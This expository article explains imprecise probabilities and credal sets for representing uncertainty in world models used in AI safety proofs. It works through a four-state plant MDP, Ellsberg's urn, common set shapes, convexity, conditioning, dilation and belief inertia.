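# Imprecise probabilities and credal sets for representing uncertainty in world models

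## World models, safety guarantees and unknown probabilities

Imprecise probability represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, or with lower and upper bounds on probabilities, where standard probability theory uses a single distribution. George Boole doubted as early as 1854 that anyone could put the strength of an expectation on a numerical scale, and the modern name goes back at least to Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Statisticians, economists, engineers and computer scientists all use imprecise probability models, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). They usually use a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions that the modeller considers possible.

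A mathematical safety guarantee for an AI system that acts in the world is a proof about a mathematical description of that world. The description usually contains probabilities that nobody knows exactly, which is why imprecise probabilities and credal sets matter for AI safety.

### What a world model does in a proof

A world model is a mathematical description of how an environment responds to a system's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety guarantee with three parts: a world model; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Without a world model, one can still prove things about a program's inputs and outputs, such as that a controller never outputs a valve setting above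 some limit, but one cannot prove that a tank connected to the valve will not burst, because that depends on how the tank behaves.

A recent experiment illustrates how much depends on the words "relative to the model". Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built an AI agent that plays unfamiliar grid games, writes down the rules as it infers them, and then proves theorems about those rules in Lean, a programming language with a small core program that checks every step of a proof. They altered two levels of one game so that the minimum number of units needed to win was one more than the player's budget. One level required 19 units with a budget of 18, and the other required 36 with a budget of 35. In all six runs, the agent produced a valid proof that no sequence of moves wins within the budget under the rules it had learned. One form of the proof gives each state a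 lower bound on the units still needed to win, and Lean checks that no legal move reduces this bound by more than the units the move uses.

Two of the six runs nevertheless got the minimum needed to win wrong, putting it at 20 and 47. The Lean proofs were valid, but the agent's models of the game were wrong. In one run the agent had missed that a block collects fuel by growing onto it, and in the other it had blamed limited range for a failed shot when the terrain was the cause. Both models therefore lacked moves that the most economical routes use, so Lean checked the inequality for too few moves. Once Pan and colleagues told the agent only that it was possible to win with less, it corrected both rules and proved bounds that agree with the game, apart from a convention about counting the final move.

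They could detect these errors because they had the game's own program and could search it exhaustively. A chemical plant or a road network has no such program to search. Their games are also deterministic, so each action has exactly one outcome. Where outcomes are random, a model can include every possible outcome and still assign the wrong probabilities.

Most current work on learned world models does little to expose such numbers. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the models used in robots and self-driving cars are good at predicting likely next states but often don't include operating assumptions or bounds on uncertainty. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyse formally as well as use for prediction. The standard model of this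 kind for random environments is the Markov decision process.

### Markov decision processes, policies and reachability

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write it as a tuple

(S, s₀, A, P, R)

where S is a finite set of states, s₀ the initial state, A a finite set of actions, P the transition function and R a reward function. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and for any fixed s and a these probabilities sum to one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever route led there. Questions about the probability of an accident need no rewards, so R can drop out.

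A policy, usually written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps the whole history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the next action, so it may use memory and randomise. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability. The value of the policy is the quantity of interest, computed in that chain. In many applications this is the expected total reward, and in safety problems it is often the probability of ever reaching a set B of bad states.

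A reachability specification puts a limit λ on that probability:

ℙ_π(◇B) ≤ λ

The diamond is the temporal logic symbol for "eventually". Related requirements include reaching a target without first passing through a bad state, and a limit that applies only to the first n steps.

To find the lowest achievable probability of reaching B, let V(s) be that probability when the system starts from s. V(s) is 1 if s is in B, and 0 if some policy avoids B from s with certainty. For every other state,

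V(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the Bellman equation for the problem. It expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors, and one can solve it by starting from zero in all the undecided states and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. For reachability, a policy that looks only at the present state and never randomises does as well as any other. Finding one takes time polynomial in the size of the model, as Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) note in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

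### A plant with four states

Suppose an industrial plant under automatic control starts in the state Normal. It then moves to Safe shutdown with estimated probability 0.90, to Degraded with 0.08, or to Failed with 0.02. In Degraded, the controller can either stop the plant at once, after which the plant fails with probability 0.06, or attempt a repair, after which the plant fails with probability 0.05. If the plant does not fail, it ends in Safe shutdown. Safe shutdown and Failed are final states. The specification allows at most a 6% chance of failure, so B = {Failed} and λ = 0.06.

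The Bellman equation solves this from the end backwards. V(Failed) = 1 and V(Safe shutdown) = 0. In Degraded the controller takes the smaller of 0.06 and 0.05, which means repair, so V(Degraded) = 0.05. Then

V(Normal) = 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.024

The best policy is to repair, which fails 2.4% of the time, so the plant passes with more than half of its allowance unused. Always stopping would fail 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.06 = 2.48% of the time, which also passes. A controller that chose between the two actions by coin toss would have a failure rate between these two.

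The result is provably correct for this MDP, but it is much less reliable as advice to the plant's operators, because the preference for repair rests on a gap of 0.08 percentage points. If the true probability of failure after a repair were 0.07 instead of 0.05, repairing would give 2.56% and stopping would be the better policy. Badings and colleagues warn that estimates from data carry statistical error and that optimal policies are usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

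### Chance and ignorance

The 0.02 probability of failure from Normal involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is aleatoric uncertainty, or chance, which means that even someone who knew the true probability could not tell whether the plant will fail on its next run. There is also epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, because nobody knows the true probability, which might be 0.01 or 0.05.

Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. If the car is accelerated repeatedly with the same force, it will reach slightly different speeds because of many small effects that no one can track. A probability distribution describes this variation well. The engineers also know the car's mass only to within a range, 950 to 1,050 kg. The mass affects the acceleration but does not vary between trials, and without further information there is no logical ground for calling one mass in the range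 more probable than another. Weighing the car more accurately would narrow the range but would not remove the variation between trials.

In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty occur together, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. Wind loads on a building are random, and engineers estimate the statistics of that randomness from historical records. Those estimates are themselves uncertain, though Li and colleagues expect them to improve as the records grow. The plant's transition probabilities are uncertain in the same way. Risk assessment guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly distinguishes the randomness of events inside a risk model from uncertainty about how to formulate the model.

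The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty may not be fundamental. A coin toss is the textbook example of aleatory uncertainty, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the outcome better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this example that the two kinds can be distinguished only within a given model. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) had given engineers a similarly practical definition, in which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.

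Machine-learning researchers have raised a harder objection, about measurement. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the field uses the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in contradictory ways. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, gives an example. Suppose that only two hypotheses remain, and each predicts a different outcome with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that remain.

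This is a problem for anyone who wants a single score for how ignorant a system is, but it matters less for a safety proof about an MDP. The modeller has already decided what counts as chance by writing down states and transition probabilities. The remaining ignorance is about which transition function is true, and the modeller can list the candidates without scoring them.

### What the estimates leave out

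Suppose the plant's engineers, when pressed about how far each estimate might be off, give the following ranges.

| Transition | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to Safe shutdown | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Normal to Degraded | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Normal to Failed | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Degraded to Failed, after stop | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Degraded to Failed, after repair | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

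The three probabilities out of Normal must still sum to one, and after either action in Degraded the remaining probability goes to Safe shutdown. Repair has the lower estimate but a much wider range, which could happen if operators stop the plant routinely but have attempted the repair only a few times.

Averaging over all this to get one number per transition loses information about how well each probability is known. Consider two other plants, each with an estimated 2% chance of failure per run. The first has failed in 200 of 10,000 logged runs. The second is new. Its engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that the design is sound and fails in 0.5% of runs, and a 20% chance that it has a flaw and fails in 8%. The average is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.02, so an MDP with averaged probabilities contains the same 0.02 for both plants.

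The two estimates are equivalent for a bet on a single run but very different for a guarantee. If the limit on the failure probability is 6%, the new plant has a one in five chance of exceeding it, yet a proof from the averaged model will still certify the plant. The two estimates also respond differently to evidence. One failure hardly changes the estimate for the first plant, but for the second it raises the probability of a flaw from 20% to 80% and the chance of failure on the next run from 2% to 6.5%.

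Averaging also distorts predictions over several runs. The averaged model treats runs as independent and gives two failures in a row a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Under the engineer's own opinion of the new plant, the probability is 0.02 × 0.065 = 0.0013, more than three times as high, because a first failure suggests a flaw, which makes a second failure more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of the effect. Suppose two events are independent under each of two distributions, with probability 1/3 each under the first and 2/3 each under the second. In the average of the two distributions, each event has probability 1/2, but both occur together with probability 5/18, rather than the 1/4 that independence would require.

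A Bayesian can fairly answer that the mistake is keeping only the mean of the engineer's opinion. A full distribution over the possible failure rates preserves the difference between the plants, because it shows how much new evidence would change each estimate, a property philosophers call resiliency. This answer works for the new plant because its engineer supplied weights of 80% and 20%. It works less well for the car of unknown mass, or for a repair that almost nobody has tried, because any weights would be guesses and the guarantee would depend on them.

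Keeping a range of probabilities without weights avoids that commitment. A coin that many tosses have shown to be fair gets the single probability 0.5 for heads, while a coin about which nothing is known gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. However, the width of an interval is only a rough guide to how much evidence lies behind it. If one witness reports a bias towards heads and an equally reliable witness reports a bias towards tails, the interval is wide even though there is plenty of testimony.

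The 2.4% figure for the four-state plant is proved for only one transition function, but the engineers' ranges allow infinitely many. A guarantee that covers those ranges must name a policy and show that its chance of failure is at most 6% under every one of those functions. The point estimates do not show whether such a guarantee exists for repair, for stopping, or for neither.

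## Credal sets and the bounds they give

### Lower and upper values

The engineers' ranges for the plant's Normal state define a credal set. Its members are all the probability distributions over Safe shutdown, Degraded and Failed that keep each probability within its range. The set is convex, because a weighted average of any two members also stays within the ranges, and closed, because the ranges include their end values. The probabilities of Degraded and Failed determine that of Safe shutdown, so the set is a rectangle.

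| Safe shutdown | Degraded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For a credal set K and an event A, the lower and upper probabilities are

P_low(A) = min over p in K of p(A)

P_up(A) = max over p in K of p(A)

The member that makes A most probable makes "not A" least probable, so P_up(A) = 1 − P_low(not A). For a quantity f that takes the value f(x) when the outcome is x, the lower expectation is

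E_low(f) = min over p in K of Σ p(x) f(x)

and the upper expectation is the corresponding maximum, which equals −E_low(−f). An event is the special case of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a run ending in Safe shutdown costs nothing, a move to Degraded costs $1 million and a failure costs $20 million. The point estimates give an expected cost of $480,000. Over the credal set, the expected cost ranges from $240,000 to $1.15 million. Both extremes occur at corners of the rectangle, as they would for any other quantity, because an expected value is linear in the probabilities.

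Bounds on the probabilities of events carry less information than bounds on expectations. Suppose the engineers also know that degradation and failure have a common cause, so that their probabilities rise together along the straight line from the first corner in the table to the last. This line gives every event the same lower and upper probability as the whole rectangle. Suppose also that a contract pays the operator $1 million if the plant degrades and costs it $2 million if the plant fails. The contract's expected value lies between −$60,000 and $130,000 over the rectangle, but between $20,000 and $50,000 over the line. Someone with only the event bounds could not tell whether the contract loses money on average.

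### Walley's buying and selling prices

Peter Walley interpreted these bounds in terms of bets. His theory treats a quantity f as a gamble, meaning an uncertain reward. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that a person has a single fair price for each gamble and will buy below it and sell above it. De Cooman and Zaffalon explain the objection to this assumption in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*. Someone with little information may have no real preference between buying and selling at a given price, so a forced choice would be arbitrary.

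Walley therefore uses two prices. The lower prevision, his term for the lower expectation, is the highest price at which the person will buy the gamble. The upper prevision is the lowest price at which the person will sell it. Between the two, the person may do neither. Someone whose beliefs match the plant's credal set would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if the plant goes straight from Normal to Failed, and would sell that ticket for $5 or more. The formal part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces the idea to C.A.B. Smith, who in 1961 questioned the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti's assumption that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be willing to sell at it.

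The prices have to be consistent with one another, a requirement that Walley called coherence. For a finite number of outcomes, De Cooman and Zaffalon reduce it to three conditions, which must hold for all gambles f and g and every number λ ≥ 0:

1. E_low(f) ≥ min f
2. E_low(f + g) ≥ E_low(f) + E_low(g)
3. E_low(λf) = λ E_low(f)

Under condition 1, a gamble that pays at least $3 whatever happens is worth at least $3. Condition 2 holds because buying two gambles separately is one way of buying their sum. It is an inequality, rather than the equality that ordinary expectations satisfy, because two gambles can hedge each other and be worth more together than apart. Condition 3 makes prices proportional to stakes, which is reasonable if the person values each unit of reward equally.

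*Convex Imprecise Previsions* notes that coherence is stricter than avoiding certain loss. A person who pays $60 for a $100 ticket on an event and $50 for a $100 ticket against it is certain to lose $10. Another person might pay up to $4 for a ticket on Degraded and $1 for a ticket on Failed, but at most $3 for a ticket that wins in either case. No combination of these purchases guarantees a loss, but the prices are incoherent because the person would pay $5 for the first two tickets, which together have the same payout as the third.

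By the envelope theorem, a lower expectation is coherent if and only if it is the lower envelope of some set of distributions, meaning that each gamble's price is its smallest expected value over the set. A lower envelope satisfies condition 2 because the distribution that minimises the expected value of f + g gives f an expected value of at least E_low(f) and g at least E_low(g). The other two conditions are immediate. For the converse, given coherent prices, the required set contains every distribution under which each gamble's expected value is at least its buying price. This set is closed and convex, and coherence guarantees that it is not empty and that its lower envelope reproduces the original prices, so coherent lower expectations and credal sets are equivalent representations.

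The theorem does not specify what the members of the set represent. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who developed a theory of credal sets from the 1970s onwards, distinguishes two cases in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999). A person's probability judgement is imprecise if they are committed to one distribution but cannot identify it, and indeterminate if, having considered the matter, they regard several distributions as permissible to use. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe a related reading, sensitivity analysis, in which one ideal distribution exists and the set contains the candidates for it. This reading suits the plant because a proof about an MDP assumes one true transition function.

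### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

The best-known example of a credal set comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set gives red a probability of exactly 1/3, blue any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the remainder. Four bets each pay $100 if the marble drawn is one of the colours shown.

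| Bet | Wins on | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| II | Blue | $0 | $66.67 |
| III | Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. No single distribution can justify both preferences for someone who maximises expected winnings. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II requires r > b, while preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. Ranking the bets by lower expectation, however, gives both preferences. The lower expectations also illustrate the hedging that condition 2 allows. A ticket on blue and a ticket on yellow each have a lower expectation of zero, but holding both amounts to bet IV, which is worth $66.67.

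In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people do not wish to follow the standard axioms in such cases. He described them as acting as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they do not expect it to happen. This is less pessimistic than ranking bets by their lower expectations alone. A credal set does not by itself require either decision rule.

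The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people may also make these choices because they suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage. This would explain the pattern with ordinary probabilities and some game theory. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum comment, similarly compares the gap between lower and upper probability to the spread between buying and selling prices in a stock market, which widens before an earnings call because other traders may know more. The encyclopedia also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers usually assume. None of this affects the bounds in the table, which follow from the contents of the urn.

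### Common shapes of credal sets

The urn's credal set follows from counting marbles, but in most applications the modeller has an estimate and must decide which distributions near it to include. The choice matters most for outcomes whose estimated probability is low or zero. Suppose a fire could also break out in the plant's Normal state, but the logs contain no fires, so the estimate is 0.90 for Safe shutdown, 0.08 for Degraded, 0.02 for Failed and 0 for Fire. The table compares five kinds of set around this estimate, each sized so that the upper probability of Failed is 0.05.

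| Set | Size | Range for Failed | Range for Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability intervals | Engineers' ranges | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0 unless the engineers add a range |
| Epsilon-contamination | ε = 0.031 | 0.019 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.031 |
| L1 ball | r = 0.06 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | r = 0.0163 | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0 |
| Wasserstein ball | r = 0.03 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.025 |

**Probability intervals** put a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each outcome. They suit a modeller who can judge outcomes one at a time, or who has a separate error margin for each. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) gives the lower probability of an event with several outcomes as the larger of two numbers: the sum of the lower bounds for outcomes in the event, and one minus the sum of the upper bounds for outcomes outside it. Intervals cannot express links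 between outcomes, such as the common cause that reduced the plant's rectangle to a line.

**Epsilon-contamination** contains every distribution of the form (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where P₀ is the estimate and Q can be any distribution. It describes a model that is right except in a fraction ε of cases, about which the modeller knows nothing. The lower expectation is (1 − ε) times the estimated expectation plus ε times the lowest value of f. The set is lopsided because a small probability can rise by almost ε but can fall only by a fraction ε of itself. If the estimated failure probability is 0.02, for example, the set does not include 0.01 until ε reaches one half.

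**An L1 ball** contains every distribution P with Σ |P(x) − P₀(x)| ≤ r, so up to r/2 of the probability can move from any outcomes to any others. It limits the total error but not where the error lies. A shift of 0.03 counts equally toward r for every outcome, although it is minor for Safe shutdown and more than doubles the probability of failure.

**A Kullback-Leibler ball** contains every distribution P with Σ P(x) log(P(x)/P₀(x)) ≤ r, where P₀ is the estimate and r is the radius. The sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easily data from P can be distinguished from data from P₀, so the ball suits a modeller who believes the estimate is statistically close to the truth. The divergence is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome with P₀(x) = 0. If P₀ gives a fire zero probability, then no radius is large enough to include a distribution in which a fire is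 possible. Reversing the roles of P and P₀ allows such distributions, but excludes every distribution that gives zero probability to an outcome with P₀(x) > 0.

**A Wasserstein ball** needs a distance between outcomes. It contains every P that can be made from P₀ by moving probability between outcomes, provided that the amounts moved, each multiplied by the distance it travels, add up to at most r. The table places Safe shutdown, Degraded, Failed and Fire one unit apart in that order. Moving 0.03 from Degraded to Failed therefore reaches the limit, while only 0.015 could move from Safe shutdown to Failed, which is twice as far. The ball suits errors such as a slightly wrong position reading, where the truth is probably near the estimate. The bounds depend on the chosen distances, so a modeller who places catastrophe far from normal operation has largely assumed that sudden catastrophes are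 rare.

### Related representations

Several other ways of representing uncertainty resemble credal sets but support different conclusions. A distribution over distributions, for example, adds weights to the candidates. The new plant's engineer put weights on two possible failure rates. A credal set that keeps the two rates without the weights gives a range of 0.5% to 8%, which is less informative but stays correct if the weights are wrong.

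An ensemble is a finite collection of models, such as five neural networks trained from different random starting points. The mixtures of their predictions form a credal set, but the true distribution may lie outside it. For example, if the training data contain no failures, all five networks may put the probability of failure close to zero.

Belief functions, from the theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, are more closely related to credal sets. A belief function assigns non-negative masses to sets of outcomes, and the belief in an event is the total mass of the sets contained in it. Ellsberg's urn fits this form, with a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the pair {blue, yellow}. Every belief function is the lower envelope of a set of distributions, as the historical part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes.

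Not every credal set has a lower probability that is a belief function. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, cite the set of distributions over four outcomes that give each outcome a probability between 0.15 and 0.40. The lower probability is 0.15 for a single outcome, 0.30 for a pair and 0.60 for a triple. To match these values, a belief function would need a mass of 0.15 on each single outcome, zero on each pair and 0.15 on each triple. These masses total 1.20, so the set of all four outcomes would need a mass of −0.20, but a belief function's masses cannot be negative. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, also considers belief functions too narrow for some common types of uncertainty, though he adds that credal sets may carry too little information for some purposes.

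A conformal prediction set is a set of outcomes, whereas a credal set is a set of probability distributions. A conformal method might predict {Safe shutdown, Degraded} for the plant's next state. Such predictions are guaranteed to contain the actual outcome at least 95% of the time if past and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The prediction does not bound the probability of each outcome in the current state, so it is not enough to compute the expected cost of a run.

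### Does the set need to be convex?

Making a credal set convex does not change its bounds. The expected value of a quantity under a mixture of two distributions lies between its expected values under the two, so adding mixtures to the set cannot lower the minimum or raise the maximum. Any non-empty set therefore has the same lower expectations as its closed convex hull, which is the smallest closed convex set that contains it.

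The added mixtures can still contradict what the modeller knows. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe a die whose maker has favoured either 1 over 2 or 2 over 1, so that the favoured face has probability 3/12 and the other 1/12. Averaging the two possible distributions gives a fair die, but the modeller knows the die is biased.

Making a set of distributions convex can break independence. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, p, is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and two tosses are independent whatever p is. The set of distributions for a single toss is convex, but the set for two tosses is not. Averaging the two-toss distributions for p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 gives a 0.3 probability of heads on each toss and a 0.13 probability of two heads, whereas independence would require 0.09.

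| Two tosses | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Heads, tails | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Tails, heads | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Tails, tails | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Under the average, each toss lands heads with probability 0.30. If the tosses were independent, two heads would have probability 0.09, but the probability under the average is 0.13, so the average does not describe any coin with a fixed bias.

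Kyburg and Pittarelli turn this into a betting argument. Suppose someone treats the average as permissible and trades at its odds. They buy a ticket for $13 that pays $100 if the coin lands heads twice, and they sell a ticket for $25.50 that pays $150 if it lands heads then tails. If p is the coin's probability of heads, their opponent's expected profit is −250p² + 150p − 12.50 dollars. This is zero when p is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive in between, peaking at $10 when p is 0.3. If p is between those extremes, the person will almost certainly lose money over many repetitions at the same odds.

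The argument works against someone who will trade at the odds of any member of the hull, as Levi's theory permits, but not against someone who trades at Walley's prices. The lower probability of two heads is 0.01 and the upper probability of heads then tails is 0.25, so Walley's trader would pay at most $1 for the first ticket and ask at least $37.50 for the second.

Levi's theory is also the one in which convexity can change a decision, because the theory permits any option that is best under at least one member of the set. In one of his examples, a gamble wins $45 if a hypothesis is true and loses $55 if it is false, a second gamble has the payoffs reversed, and a third option pays nothing. If the set contains only certainty that the hypothesis is true and certainty that it is false, only the two gambles are permissible. A convex set containing both also contains their even mixture, under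 which each gamble loses $5 on average, so the third option becomes permissible too.

Levi argued that credal sets should be convex because someone torn between two distributions should not rule out any potential resolution of the conflict, and every weighted average of the two is a potential resolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his reasons for singling out averages unclear. His argument is weaker still if the set lists candidates for one true distribution, since the average of two candidates need not be a candidate. Not all definitions require convexity. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* applies the term "credal set" to any set of distributions, convex or not, and *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) defines a strong form of independence that neither requires nor prohibits convexity.

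Using the hull does not affect a safety proof that needs only an upper probability from the finished set, but it can loosen the bound if more information arrives later. Suppose the two tosses represent two pumps of the same design, with heads meaning failure, and tests then establish that each pump fails with probability 0.3. The original set now contains one distribution, in which both pumps fail with probability 0.09. The hull still contains every mixture with an average failure rate of 0.3, and its upper probability that both pumps fail is 0.13.

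## Updating a set of distributions on evidence

### Conditioning every member

The usual way to update a credal set K on evidence B is to apply Bayes' rule to each of its members. The updated lower expectation of a quantity f is then

E_low(f | B) = min over p in K of E_p(f | B)

where E_p(f | B) is the ordinary conditional expectation under p. Walley's name for this way of updating is the generalised Bayes rule.

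Suppose the operators of the four-state plant learn only that it has left Normal without reaching Safe shutdown. The probability that it has failed is then the probability of Failed divided by the sum of the probabilities of Failed and Degraded. The point estimates give 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. Over the engineers' ranges, the lowest value is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.15) = 0.06 and the highest is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.04) = 0.56. Dividing one bound by another does not give these figures. The upper probability of Failed and the lower probability of the evidence are both 0.05, but no distribution in the set has both values, so their ratio of 1 is not the updated upper probability of Failed.

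The rule also has a justification in terms of bets. Consider buying f at a price r, on the understanding that the deal lapses if B does not happen. The highest acceptable price is the r that solves

E_low(1_B × (f − r)) = 0

where 1_B is 1 if B happens and 0 otherwise. If the lower probability of B is positive, coherence leaves only one solution, which is the minimum over the conditioned members. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (2016) shows that the equation must hold even under weaker consistency requirements, though it may then have several solutions.

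The rule does not work on its own if the lower probability of B is zero, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero for some members of the set. De Cooman and Zaffalon compare two options. Natural extension gives the most cautious bounds that are coherent with the original set. In this case those bounds are vacuous, meaning they run from the lowest to the highest value that f can take if B is true. Regular extension ignores the members that gave B zero probability and conditions the rest on B.

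The difference can be large. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) considers two coins that always land the same way up, with nothing else known about them. Suppose the first coin lands heads. The lower probability of this was zero, so natural extension lets the second coin's probability of heads be anything from 0 to 1. Regular extension gives exactly 1, which is the better answer because the coins always match. Miranda shows in *Updating coherent previsions on finite spaces* that, when the number of outcomes is finite, one can always use regular extension to find the most informative bounds that coherence allows. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) attributes the problem to lower expectations carrying too little information about events of probability zero, and avoids it by starting from the set of gambles that a person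 would accept.

### Dilation

Conditioning can widen the bounds on a probability, and in some cases it does so whatever the evidence turns out to be. Let X be a fair coin and Y an independent coin whose probability of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and reports only whether they match.

Before the report, every member of the credal set gives X a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads. The coins match if both land heads, with probability q/2, or both land tails, with probability (1 − q)/2. The total is 1/2 for every q, so

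P(X heads | match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q

P(X heads | differ) = ((1 − q)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − q

As q runs from 0 to 1, both of these probabilities range from 0 to 1 too. Whichever report comes, the probability of heads on X therefore widens from exactly 1/2 to the interval [0, 1]. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman call this effect dilation, and in 1993 they worked out which sets of distributions are prone to it.

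The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation is a defect. In his example, Jack knows whether some statement is true and Mark has no idea. Jack paints over a fair coin, writes the statement on one side and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and tosses the coin in front of Mark. Mark seems to learn nothing about whether the coin landed heads by seeing which sentence is face up, yet conditioning each distribution in his set on what he sees changes his probability for heads from 1/2 to [0, 1]. White also appeals to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which a rational person who knows what their probability will be tomorrow should adopt it today. Mark knows that he will end up at [0, 1] whichever sentence lands face up, so he should be at [0, 1] before the toss, which is absurd for a coin he knows to be fair.

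James Joyce, a philosopher who defends credal sets, replied that dilation is correct. The report about the two coins is irrelevant to X only if q is exactly 1/2. A match is good evidence of heads for someone who thinks q is 0.9, and good evidence of tails for someone who thinks it is 0.1. A person with no view about q has to allow for both. Joyce answered the Reflection argument by saying that the two reports lead to different sets, even though both give heads the interval [0, 1]. The members with high q make heads probable after a match, and the members with low q make it probable after a mismatch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that each member satisfies Reflection on its own, since the average of q and 1 − q is 1/2.

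In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey finds this reply inadequate because Reflection concerns only Mark's confidence in heads, while the two states differ in what he believes about the link between heads and the statement. Such differences do not block the principle when probabilities are precise. For example, someone who will have a credence of 0.5 tomorrow that Amanda came to a party should have the same credence today, even if tomorrow's clue might link her to either of two other guests. Topey also argues that Joyce's distinction would force Mark to begin with different attitudes to the statement and its negation, although Mark has no evidence favouring either.

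When a credal set lists candidates for one true distribution, frequencies support Joyce's conclusion. If someone tosses X and Y many times, X will land heads in a fraction q of the matching pairs, so a claim that this fraction is 1/2 is false whenever Y is biased. White's argument has more force against credal sets that describe a person's confidence, though imprecise probabilities may not be the cause of the problem there either. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories.

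### Inertia

A set can also fail to respond to evidence that ought to narrow it. Suppose a credal set contains every prior distribution over a coin's bias, and 1,000 tosses give 500 heads. For any number between 0 and 1, some prior in the set, updated on these tosses, still gives the next toss that probability of heads, even though most people would conclude that the coin is close to fair. Philosophers call this effect belief inertia, and Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* explains that it persists after any finite number of tosses.

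Beta distributions, a standard family of priors for a coin's bias, make the reason easy to see. A beta prior has two positive parameters, α and β, which work like imagined heads and tails seen in advance. After y heads in n real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(α + y) / (α + β + n)

A beta prior with α = 3,000 and β = 1,000 has a mean of 0.75. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, its mean falls only to 3,500/5,000 = 0.70. Each prior's mean would eventually approach the true probability of heads, but the set always contains others that move more slowly.

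Joyce accepts inertia in this case because, he argues, someone who knows nothing about the bias also has no settled view of how tosses should change their opinion. As a possible remedy, he mentions but does not endorse excluding priors that give some range of biases zero probability or whose first prediction is too close to 0 or 1. Vallinder proves that this does not work, because if the set's first predictions cover an interval, every value inside it remains among the set's predictions after any finite run of tosses. The prior above illustrates the proof, since it gives every range of biases some probability and its first prediction is a moderate 0.75.

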